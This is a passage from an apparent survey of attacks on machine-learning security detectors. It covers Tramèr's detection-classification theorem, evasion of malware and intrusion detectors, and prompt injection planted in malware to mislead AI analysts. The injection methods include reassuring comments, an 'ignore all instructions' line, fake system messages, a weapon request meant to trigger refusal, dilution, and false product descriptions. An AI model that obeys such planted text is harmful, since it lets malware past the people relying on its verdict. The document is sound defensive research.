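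| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Flagged 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, flagging 70% meant a 40% false alarm rate | Every attack succeeded, with 10% more change on MNIST |
| Second network that reads intermediate values | Flagged 81% on CIFAR-10, with a 28% false alarm rate | Defeated, with 34% more change, still invisible |
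| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on MNIST, with 86% more change, which people begin to notice |
| Dropout disagreement | Flagged 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded, with 80% more change on MNIST and five times as much on CIFAR-10, where it stayed invisible |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of the alterations that had only just succeeded | Defeated with no extra change |

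Attacks often succeeded even when the attacker had limited knowledge. When the attacker and the defender each trained the extra-class detector on a different half of the data, 98% of the attacks succeeded, and they needed to change the input only 4% more than attacks on an unprotected network.

One of the failed detectors was picking up on something unrelated to deception. It used principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising variation in data, and distinguished altered MNIST digits from unaltered ones very clearly. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST images and which the attacks had changed slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 for a more basic reason.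 In 80% of cases the altered image had a higher density than the original, so it looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own.

The dropout detector came closest to working. It still flagged 60% of the altered images in the first adaptive attack, but a second attack, better suited to the detector, succeeded 98% of the time. A failed adaptive attack may therefore show only that the tester chose a poor attack, not that the detector is secure.

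They therefore recommend that developers use the strongest known attacks, then try to defeat their own detector with an attack designed for it. Developers should also test on more than MNIST and publish their code. Seven of the ten had not published theirs. They should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, preferably giving the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Accuracy can mislead even when altered inputs are common. If half the inputs are altered, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of them with no false alarms, or catch all of them while wrongly flagging 80% of the unaltered inputs.

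### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a reason to doubt detectors in general, not just the ten that were broken. Tramèr proved that a good detector can be used to build a robust classifier, although that classifier may be far too slow to use. Since robust classifiers have been very hard to build, this makes it less plausible that detection is easy.

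In the theorem, x is an honest input with the correct label y, x̂ is an altered version of x, and d(x, x̂) is the distance between them. The attacker may alter any input by a distance of at most ε.

- Risk is the probability that f(x) ≠ y, so it measures errors on honest inputs. If f can reject, rejecting an honest input counts as an error.
- Robust risk at distance ε, for a classifier that can't reject, is the probability that at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y.
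- Robust risk with detection at distance ε is the probability that f(x) ≠ y, or that at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε receives a wrong label without being rejected.

All three risks are probabilities over honest inputs drawn at random. For the two robust risks, the attacker then makes the worst possible change to each input.

**Theorem.** If a detector has risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε, then some classifier without a reject option has risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

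Tramèr explicitly constructs the classifier. The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and, if the detector returns a label, uses that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose each file is a single number, with honest harmless files at 0 and honest malicious files at 10. A detector labels files below 1 harmless and files at 9 or above malicious, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8 because a malicious file moved down by 8 lands at 2, a harmless file moved up by 8 lands at 8, and the detector rejects both.

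The classifier should then be robust at half that distance, which is 4. If an attacker moves a malicious file from 10 to 6, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches everything from 2 to 10. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs between 9 and 10, and it correctly labels them "malicious". The search could not have found an accepted input labeled "harmless". That input would be within 4 of the altered file, which is itself within 4 of the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within 8 of the original.

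The general proof works the same way. Suppose that the classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of x. There are three possibilities:

1. The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector is not robust for x.
2. The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an input x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again the detector is not robust for x.
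3. The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x itself, and rejecting an honest input is an error.

The detector therefore also fails on every honest input where the classifier fails, so the classifier's robust risk can't exceed β. The risk on honest inputs doesn't rise either, because the classifier uses the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

The classifier tolerates only half the distance that the detector does because it has to recover the right label, whereas the detector only has to flag that something is wrong. In the example, when a harmless file moves from 0 to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9. The only accepted input in that range is 9, which has the label "malicious". Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

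Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 a different label. A classifier that labels everything below 5 harmless and the rest malicious is robust at distance 4. The resulting detector rejects everything from 1 up to 9, which makes it the same detector as in the example.

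To prove the converse, suppose that the detector accepts an altered input x̂ with the wrong label. Every input within ε/2 of x̂ then has that label, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust at x. A further drawback of this direction is that the new detector rejects unaltered inputs close to the boundary, so its risk on unaltered inputs may rise as high as the classifier's robust risk.

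### An audit of fourteen detectors

The theorem lets researchers check a claim about detection against known results on classification. A claim that a detector has 75% robust accuracy (1 minus its robust risk with detection) at distance ε implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at ε/2. If the best known classifier reaches only 30% at that distance, either the developer has made an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong. Tramèr found these numbers for one CIFAR-10 detector.

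He examined 14 published detectors in this way. Many of the papers reported only separate error rates, so he added them up to get a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (error on honest inputs + false alarm rate + miss rate)

For one detector from 2021, the three rates were 5%, 20% and 19%. They add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the distance. The best known classifier at that distance had a robust accuracy of 10%. The sum counts some errors twice, so the accuracy implied by the developers' claim may have been even higher than 56%.

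The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, usually by a wide margin. None of the papers mentioned this. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for all attacks. In one case, the permitted change to an MNIST digit was larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector could be expected to catch.

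The audit doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, because the implied classifiers are slow, and slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, though he admits that nobody knows for certain. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by the amount of training data rather than by computing power, and his construction needs no extra training data and uses extra computing power only to make predictions. Better attacks later broke a number of the detectors in the audit, which supports his scepticism.

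Certified defences provide another check. Their developers prove a minimum level of robustness mathematically, so a stronger attack can't overturn the figure. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at one distance, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that distance. At twice those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results are close to what the theorem would predict, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because extra computing power clearly can help to certify a classifier.

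### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on a metric, a measure of distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Many real alterations have no such measure. Tramèr gives the example of a sticker that covers part of an image. The sticker's size, measured in adjacent pixels, does not obey the triangle inequality.

Malware provides a simpler example, in which detection is easier than classification. Suppose attackers can add features to a program but can't remove any without breaking it. Programs of family A contain feature a, and programs of family B contain feature b. An attacker can therefore turn either kind into a program with both features. A detector can reject every program that has both and never give a wrong label, but no classifier can tell which family such a program came from, however much computation it uses.

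The converse also requires a point halfway between two inputs. Two images nearly always have one, but no app is halfway between one that requests a certain permission and the same app without the request.

A limit on the size of the change is harder to justify for malware than for images. An image that changes too much becomes a picture of something else, so its correct label changes, but a malicious program can grow to ten times its size and still be malicious. If the attacker can make changes of any size, a guarantee that holds only for changes up to ε gives little protection.

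Detection and classification are even closer than the theorem implies in one common case, where there are only two labels, harmless and malicious, and only malware authors alter their files. The defender can then turn any detector into a classifier by treating every rejected file as malicious, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call the conservative mode. This needs no search, and the classifier is robust at the full distance ε instead of half. The drawback is that any harmless file the detector rejects becomes a false alarm. A separate verdict of "suspicious" is therefore useful mainly when someone can examine the file again with better evidence.

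The theorem also does not account for computing time. The search is trivial in one dimension, but for an app with 10,000 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10³³ ways to change exactly ten of them, too many for the classifier to check one by one. A detector can therefore run in milliseconds while the classifier it implies is too slow for a mail server to use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a different problem, hidden triggers planted in a model, and proves that detection can be much faster than learning for decision trees.

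Palumbo and colleagues found a more promising way around the barrier. The defender waits for a batch of unlabelled inputs and uses the whole batch, altered inputs included, to train the classifier that will label it. This is called transduction. Under their theorem, withstanding changes of size ε with transduction alone requires that a classifier robust to changes of size 2ε exist. With a reject option, a classifier robust to changes of size 2ε/3 is enough, so the defence can withstand changes three times as large on the same data. The guarantee does not apply if the learning procedure fails to find a suitable classifier.

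They also built a practical version and tested it on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. It achieved 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. This is less impressive by Tramèr's standard. He puts the best classifiers without rejection at about 79% for changes of up to 4 steps, which by the converse implies a slow detector with 79% at 8 steps. Their method is a practical advance because it is fast enough to run. It could suit a company that scans its files every night, but not a mail server that must decide about each message immediately.

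### Malware and network traffic

Altered malware and network traffic must still function, which rules out many of the alterations that succeed on images. This constraint should help defenders, but *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites research on intrusion detectors in which practical evasion was still possible and accuracy fell significantly for every model tested.

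The requirement helps only if the classifier uses features that attackers can't change without breaking the attack. Vorobeychik's hardened PDF classifier, for example, kept such features fixed in its simulated attacks. If the classifier also relies on features that are easy to add, an attacker has many ways to deceive it without changing the malicious part.

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines detectors that look at the pattern of connections between computers, and finds that their developers had tested them only on unaltered traffic. It then applies a known attack that surrounds a malicious connection with extra interactions. It uses only connections that the detector had already flagged, so every success is due to the extra interactions. The results varied by system and dataset. For some systems, the attack could not be run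 on the developers' released evaluation code, and the paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

Larger comparisons are becoming available, such as *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which covers 15 intrusion detection models, eight types of attack and three defences on the same data. It combines classification performance and attack success rate in a single index because earlier evaluations often reported them separately. The index makes ranking easier, but a defender choosing a system would still want to see the false alarm rate on its own.

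Attacks can also succeed outside the laboratory. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies Gmail, which checks files in stages because running its most advanced classifiers on every file would be too slow and expensive. One classifier decides which specialised malware classifiers should examine each file. The researchers altered malware samples to fool a classifier in this production system. This is stronger evidence than a test on a research model because Google had a strong reason to make the system secure.

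Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested added detectors most directly. They used 23,196 Android apps, about half of them malicious, and described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission. They compared a plain neural network with seven defended versions. Some had a deception detector, some had adversarial training, in which the network learns from correctly labeled altered malware, and one, PAD-SMA, had both. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 5% of validation examples as suspicious.

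The table gives the share of altered malicious apps that evaded detection. The unaware attacker tries to fool only the malware classifier, while the adaptive attacker has complete knowledge of both components. Suspicious apps count as malicious throughout.

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive, up to 10 features changed | Adaptive, no limit | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 100% | 3.1% |
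| Detector: extra "altered" class | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Detector: kernel density | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Detector: all layers of the network | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Detector: separate network (ICNN) | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 10.6% |
| Training on one kind of attack | – | 51.4% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | – | 23.3% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA: training and detector | 3.3% | 36.3% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

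The four detectors without adversarial training gave almost no protection against the adaptive attacker. Against each, the typical successful attack changed only four of 10,000 features, the same number as with no defence. Adversarial training helped much more when the attacker could change only a few features. PAD-SMA's detector was excellent against unaware attackers, but against adaptive attackers limited to a few changes, PAD-SMA did worse than a network with adversarial training and no detector.

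The results for PAD-SMA also support Carlini and Wagner's recommendation to test defenses against strong attacks. In its developers' evaluation, none of 15 attacks had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on changes. The new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time.

These success rates may overstate the danger, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed the lists of features and not the apps themselves, and some of the changes might be impossible in a working app. The adaptive attacker also had complete knowledge of the system, which few real attackers have. On the other hand, the researchers divided apps from 2011 to 2018 at random between training and testing, so the classifiers didn't have to detect malware newer than their training data, as they would in use.

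The false alarm rates matter even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose 1% of apps are malicious. The undefended network catches 97.9% of unaltered malware and has a false alarm rate of 3.1%, so about 24% of its alarms are correct. PAD-SMA catches 99.2%, but its false alarm rate is 10.4%, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. A company that installed PAD-SMA would investigate roughly three times as many apps, and an informed attacker could still usually defeat it.

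Detectors for language models have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text placed in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction. Their adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested. They still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

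## Text written to mislead AI malware analysts

Prompt injection became a problem for malware detection when security teams began passing suspicious files to language models. These models are appealing because they can explain in plain English what a program appears to do, while a conventional classifier returns only a score. However, the model's input includes text written by the malware's author, who can use it to mislead the model.

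### How text in a file reaches the model

A compiled program is usually too large for a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how security teams get around this. A conventional tool first extracts facts from the file, such as version details, timestamps, the system functions it uses and any readable text. The team's software sends these facts to the model with a question, and the model returns a verdict, a confidence level and a short explanation. A script is already text, so the model can receive all of it, including comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores.

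Some of this evidence is hard to fake. A program that records keystrokes generally needs the system functions for doing so. But its author can easily write any comment, because comments don't affect how the program runs.

The analyst's question and the contents of the file reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers train language models to follow instructions in text, and according to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), today's models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction. A Bayesian spam filter doesn't have this weakness, because no sentence in an email can change the task it performs.

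Planted text can also work without containing an instruction. A false statement about a program's purpose may influence the verdict because the model treats it as evidence.

### Three aims of planted text

Some attackers try to make AI tools classify malware as harmless. The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless arithmetic and needed no analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that over the next 15 months, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found the same comment word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. The copying is evidence that people thought the comment was worth adding, but not that it worked. The original script may not have been criminal, since Recorded Future's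 *AI Malware* describes it as written for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems.

In June 2025, Check Point found a cruder attempt in a program someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The program contained an instruction to discard all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis. The program looked half finished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

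Other attackers want the model to refuse or abandon the analysis, which helps them if the surrounding software lets a file through when it gets no answer. In September 2026, ESET described a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. In a comment near the malicious code, the group had written a request for help with a weapon, which language models are known to decline. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code. The comment is good evidence of that intention, but it isn't evidence that any scanner stopped.

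SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate case from June 2026, a Mac program containing 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and similar failures. The messages imitate the format in which an analysis tool might pass data to its model, apparently so that the model will treat its session as broken and stop the analysis. SentinelLABS worked this out by examining the file, not by testing the messages on an analysis tool.

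The third aim is dilution, in which the attacker surrounds the malicious part with so much ordinary material that the model overlooks it or never receives it. In May 2026, researchers at the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails with long passages of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One email contained a sportswear newsletter and another a whole romance novel. Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases of the technique that week, but that the company had not seen it work.

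Spammers padded their messages in much the same way in 2004, but no simple formula gives the effect of padding on a language model, so attackers have to experiment. A cruder kind of dilution tries to fill the context window. ESET mentions a software package whose author repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, hoping to use up the window before the model reached it.

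### Cloudflare's experiment with planted comments

These cases establish intent, but evidence that planted text works has to come from experiments. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes one of the largest. Cloudflare runs small scripts called Workers for its customers, and it carried out the experiment after finding a script with thousands of lines of reassurance to AI reviewers in several languages. Its researchers inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments at random places in 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They then asked seven language models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in all.

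The models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average when the files contained no planted comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 77.0% at between 1% and 10%, and to about 99% above 25%. Cloudflare concluded that planted text deceives the models in small amounts but exposes the attacker in large ones.

There is a problem with the first half of this conclusion, because the share of comments depends on the size of the file. Suppose that an attacker adds 4 KB of comments. They make up about 7% of a script that was originally 50 KB, but only 0.1% of a 4 MB script. The group with less than 1% comments therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, and the models did badly on large files whether or not anyone had added comments:

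| Size of script | Scripts | Detected, no planted comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighted by the number of scripts, the column averages are 67% with no comments, 65% with one and 67% with 20. So adding one or 20 comments to the same 100 scripts made almost no difference on average. The drop to 53.3% could come mainly from a different mix of files. For example, if 55% of the scripts in a group were larger than 3 MB and the rest were smaller than 500 KB, the detection rate would be about 53% even without planted comments.

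File size is a confounder here because it affects both the share of comments and the detection rate, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Comparing the same scripts before and after adding comments is a better way to measure the comments' effect.

That comparison does reveal some deception. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after Cloudflare added 20 comments to each. Another cheap model improved from 65% to 75%, and the three most advanced models either did not change or improved slightly. Averaging the results hides these opposite effects, including a drop that would be a serious problem for a company relying on the first model.

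Large files are a more general problem for the models. They detected between 12% and 18% of malicious files above 3 MB, regardless of the comments in them. Most of the bulk in these files was legitimate library code, which programmers reuse rather than write themselves. Some files exceeded the models' context windows, so the researchers had to shorten them, but the models also missed malicious code in files that fitted. The library code dilutes the malicious code without any deceptive wording, and this need not be deliberate, because honest developers also bundle large libraries.

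### Why more deception can be easier to detect

The other half of Cloudflare's conclusion, about large amounts of text, is better supported. Adding 1,000 comments to every script raised the seven models' average detection rate from 68% to 75%. Five models improved, and the one that had gone from 65% to 75% with 20 comments reached 91%.

Planted text falsely suggests that a file is harmless, but it is also evidence that somebody wanted to influence the analyst. A single reassuring comment is weak evidence of this, because honest programmers write such comments too. Hardly any honest programmer writes a thousand of them, though, so repeating the same reassurance makes the file more suspicious without making the text much more persuasive.

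Suppose that 1% of scripts are malicious, and that a single reassuring comment is twice as common in malicious scripts as in honest ones. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the probability that a script is malicious from 1% to about 2%. If a thousand such comments in one script are 1,000 times as common in malicious scripts as in honest ones, finding them raises that probability from 1% to about 91%. An attacker therefore does best with enough text to affect the verdict but not enough to stand out, and that amount varies by model.

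Cloudflare's figure of about 99% for heavily commented files still needs some caution because it comes mostly from small scripts, where detection was already 94% to 100%, and leaves out malformed answers. Cloudflare reports that two of the advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer when files had very many comments, so an attacker hoping for a refusal might do better with more text.

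All 100 scripts were also malicious or abusive, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. A model that labeled every script malicious would have scored 100%. In Cloudflare's results, one model detected 68% of the scripts with 1,000 comments in English and 82% with 1,000 in Russian, describing the Russian text as a sign of social engineering. If that model is also more likely to flag harmless scripts with Russian comments, Russian-speaking developers will get more false alarms.

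### Must planted text be detectable?

Between January 2025 and July 2026, Cisco Talos collected 84 samples of real malware containing planted text and sorted them into four families, including FRUITSHELL (Fetterman). In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The typical comment presumably did worse, but adding one could still be worthwhile for an attacker because it takes seconds.

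Fetterman also makes a stronger claim, which is that text of this kind must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Planted text can influence a model only if the model receives it.
2. The model can make use of it only if it is in plain, readable form.
3. A scanner can search any text that is in plain, readable form.
4. A scanner that searches the text can tell planted text from ordinary text.

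The first is hard to dispute, and the third is nearly as hard to dispute if the scanner looks in the right place. The other two raise problems for the claim.

#### Hidden and encoded text

Software that reads the source code of the phishing emails receives every word of the novel, even though the tiny font hides it from people. Hiding the text also helps the defender, because a scanner can look for long passages that no recipient could see, and there are few legitimate reasons to hide a novel in an email.

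A better objection is that an attacker might encode the planted text. A search of the original file would then find nothing, but the analysis tool might decode the text before passing it to the model, and some models can decode simple encodings themselves. The second premise should therefore be that the text has to be readable to the model, even if it isn't plaintext in the file. Defenders can scan exactly what the model receives, after all unpacking and decoding, and treat unexplained encoded passages as suspicious. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the scanner may not recognise an encoding that the model can read.

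#### Harmless-looking wording

The fourth premise is the weakest. A scanner can easily find text telling an AI to ignore all instructions, because ordinary programs rarely contain it. A false statement that looks like normal product information is much harder to find.

Choi and colleagues tested this difference. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had rated as malicious. They added text that presented each program as part of a legitimate security product. The text contained no instructions to the model, and the programs never executed it. Gemini changed its verdict to harmless for 30 of the 35. When the researchers used explicit commands instead, none of the verdicts changed.

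Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did better and rated none of the 35 altered programs harmless. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. A milder verdict could move a file down an analyst's queue. These two numbers may overstate the effect of the text, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs using Gemini's original verdicts rather than each model's own.

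The story also had to fit the program. Gemini rated only 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs as harmless. Many of the 40 resembled software for taking over routers and other small devices, and it is less plausible that a program of that kind is a security product.

All of the planted text in this experiment was readable, and the extraction tool passed it to the model as intended, but it was not recognisable as deception. A scanner that flagged every program containing a product description would also flag most legitimate programs.

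In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) found a similar gap with prompt-shield, his open-source prompt injection detector. He tested it on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that he had not used to design it. Its word patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler ones, which lacked the telltale words. Even the subtler attacks gave the model an instruction, unlike the product descriptions that deceived Gemini, so a detector of instructions would probably do worse on a purely descriptive story.

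He also tested a detector that compares a text's wording with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its synonym table reworded them. The test was small, but it was run by the tool's own developer, who had little reason to make the tool look bad. The result also agrees with the broader failure that Nasr and colleagues found in 2025.

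#### Dilution without instructions

Dilution avoids the fourth premise altogether, because a real newsletter or a popular software library contains no deceptive wording to find.

A defender can detect the imbalance between the irrelevant text and the content that matters, as when a short phishing message is attached to a hidden novel, or 99.9% of a script's code has nothing to do with what the script does. Such an imbalance is much weaker evidence in a script, because many legitimate scripts include large libraries. In Cloudflare's sample, a third of the scripts were over 3 MB. All of these were malicious or abusive, but an alarm for large files would presumably also flag many legitimate scripts.

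Fetterman's claim is therefore true of crude commands, which make up much of what researchers have found in real malware so far, but not in general. Although attackers can't hide planted text from every scanner, they can make it resemble legitimate text so closely that catching it would cause too many false alarms.

### Treating planted text as evidence

Fetterman's main recommendation still holds despite these objections. He argues that an analysis tool should always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Under this rule, a comment addressed to AI reviewers counts against the file. The model treats the comment as one more fact about the program, like an unusual system function, and doesn't have to determine whether to follow it.

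Talos built a tool called CAIRN to look for such text and related traces. It examines information about files without downloading or running them. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), CAIRN sorts its findings into three tiers. A file in the lowest tier is only known to contain strings related to AI, a file in the middle tier has a combination of traces that suggests a working AI component, and the highest tier is for confirmed malware families.

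The tiers are necessary because a prompt in a file may not be meant to mislead an analyst. CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that CAIRN found, has four commercial language models vote on its next action on an infected computer, so its prompts are part of how the malware works. Many legitimate applications that use language models also contain prompts. A detector that flags every prompt would catch CLOSEDQUORUM, but it would also flag those applications.

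#### Separating data from instructions

The easiest way to separate the file from the question is to instruct the model not to trust the file. Choi and colleagues tested this on the same 35 programs. They told Gemini that attackers control the strings, section names and other details in a file, and that it should treat any claim in the file about the program as unverified. The number of harmless verdicts fell from 29 (one fewer than in the earlier run) to 15. Every verdict that changed moved in the right direction, so the instruction clearly helped, but 43% of the malicious programs still passed as harmless.

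Special markers around the file's contents have a similar limit. The Mac program with the 38 fake messages imitated such markers so that a model might mistake part of the file for a message from the analysis tool. Markers are useful only if the attacker can't guess them or if the tool removes imitations before passing the file to the model.

Stronger separation keeps some text away from the model entirely. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a different paper with the same short title, tested AI tools that look for flaws in source code. Telling the model to distrust comments helped little, but analysing the code separately without comments, or filtering out unverifiable comments beforehand, helped much more.

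Cloudflare likewise recommends removing comments before analysis. This is easy for scripts, where a program can reliably identify comments and remove them without changing what the code does. Filtering out misleading text is harder in compiled malware, because the readable text that Choi and colleagues exploited is mixed with text that analysts need, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers.

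Choi and colleagues propose checking the claims instead. If a program contains the name of a software company, a conventional tool can check whether it also has that company's valid digital signature. The tool then labels the claim for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. This approach is sensible because the result of a signature check doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, but they did not test it. Many legitimate programs also have no signature, so an unverified claim isn't enough to classify a program as malicious.

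#### Comparing independent analyses

A defender can also run two analyses that planted text should affect differently, and investigate when they disagree. For example, the defender can have the same model classify a script with and without its comments, much like blurring an image and checking whether its label changes. If the model classifies the script as malicious without the comments and harmless with them, the comments caused the change, and a person should read them.

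Another version uses different models. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese report on the GuardBreaker case, includes ESET's advice to check verdicts against several models and to investigate further when a model gives no answer. In Choi and colleagues' results, Gemini rated 30 altered programs as harmless, and neither of the other two models rated any of those 30 as harmless, so comparing verdicts would have revealed a disagreement in every case.

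But models also disagree when nobody is deceiving them. On Cloudflare's original scripts, the most sensitive model detected 90% and the least sensitive 59%, so they disagreed on at least about 31 of the 100 scripts. A disagreement is a reason to look again, but it is weak evidence of deception unless the defender knows how often the models normally disagree.

The analyses also have to fail for different reasons. Munirathinam tested a combination of detectors on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained hidden instructions. One detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had worked perfectly on his earlier artificial documents but caught none of the 30. The combination, without its trained classifier, caught 22. His published scores imply that it wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents, a false alarm rate of 10%. If 1% of documents contained hidden instructions, only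 about 7% of the combination's alarms would be correct.

In another of his tests, the full combination of detectors caught all 20 attacks even though the attacker completely evaded the writing-style detector. That is encouraging, but the attacker had adapted to only that detector, and one who adapted to all of them at once would be a harder test.

Altering a file can make two very different kinds of analysis fail for unrelated reasons. Choi and colleagues also tested their altered programs on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. It had detected 39 of the 50 originals but missed 10 of those 39 after the alteration. Defender doesn't interpret product descriptions, so the researchers attribute the misses to changes in the structure of the file.

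Comparing language models helps least against dilution, since every model receives the same oversized file. Cloudflare suggests separating the script's own code from the libraries around it so that the model can focus on that code. Defenders can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can watch what it does. Comments have no effect there because they never execute. Juraj Janosik of ESET argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) that such additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. But attackers have been trying to evade sandboxes for much longer than they have been writing to language models, and the program Check Point found in 2025 included several checks for whether it was running in a sandbox.

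## Detecting false data in training sets and forecasts

False data in a training set can affect every verdict the system gives afterwards, whereas a comment planted in a script affects only the verdict on that script. Systems that forecast exploits are especially exposed because part of their evidence comes from public websites where anyone can post.

### A forecaster that read Twitter

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, used tweets to predict which software flaws attackers were exploiting. From February 2014 to January 2015, they collected tweets containing "CVE", the prefix of the standard identifier for a published flaw. About 32,000 people posted 287,717 tweets that named a specific flaw. After the researchers dropped flaws that were already public when collection began, 5,865 remained. They labeled a flaw as exploited if Symantec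 had an antivirus or intrusion-prevention signature for it, which was true of 77 flaws, or 1.3%.

The classifier used 67 features. Thirty-one recorded particular words, such as "exploit" and "patch", and 12 described activity on Twitter, such as the number of retweets and the average age of the accounts. The other 24 came from vulnerability databases and from CVSS, the standard score for a flaw's severity. The researchers manually removed words tied to one famous flaw, because such words would soon stop being useful. A linear support vector machine then multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold.

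Predictions based on the severity score alone never reached 9% precision. When the researchers fed tweets to their own classifier one at a time, it had 45% precision and flagged exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's signatures appeared.

These figures may count some correct warnings as false alarms, such as warnings about Linux flaws, because Symantec sold no security product for Linux. The researchers also mixed training and test cases from the same year, so the figures don't show how quickly the classifier would go out of date.

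### Three simulated attackers

Anyone can open a Twitter account, so the researchers simulated three attackers who add fake tweets to both the training and test data.

| Attacker | What the fake tweets imitate | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Blabbering" | Nothing; they combine random flaws with random security words | Above 50%, even with 1 million fake tweets |
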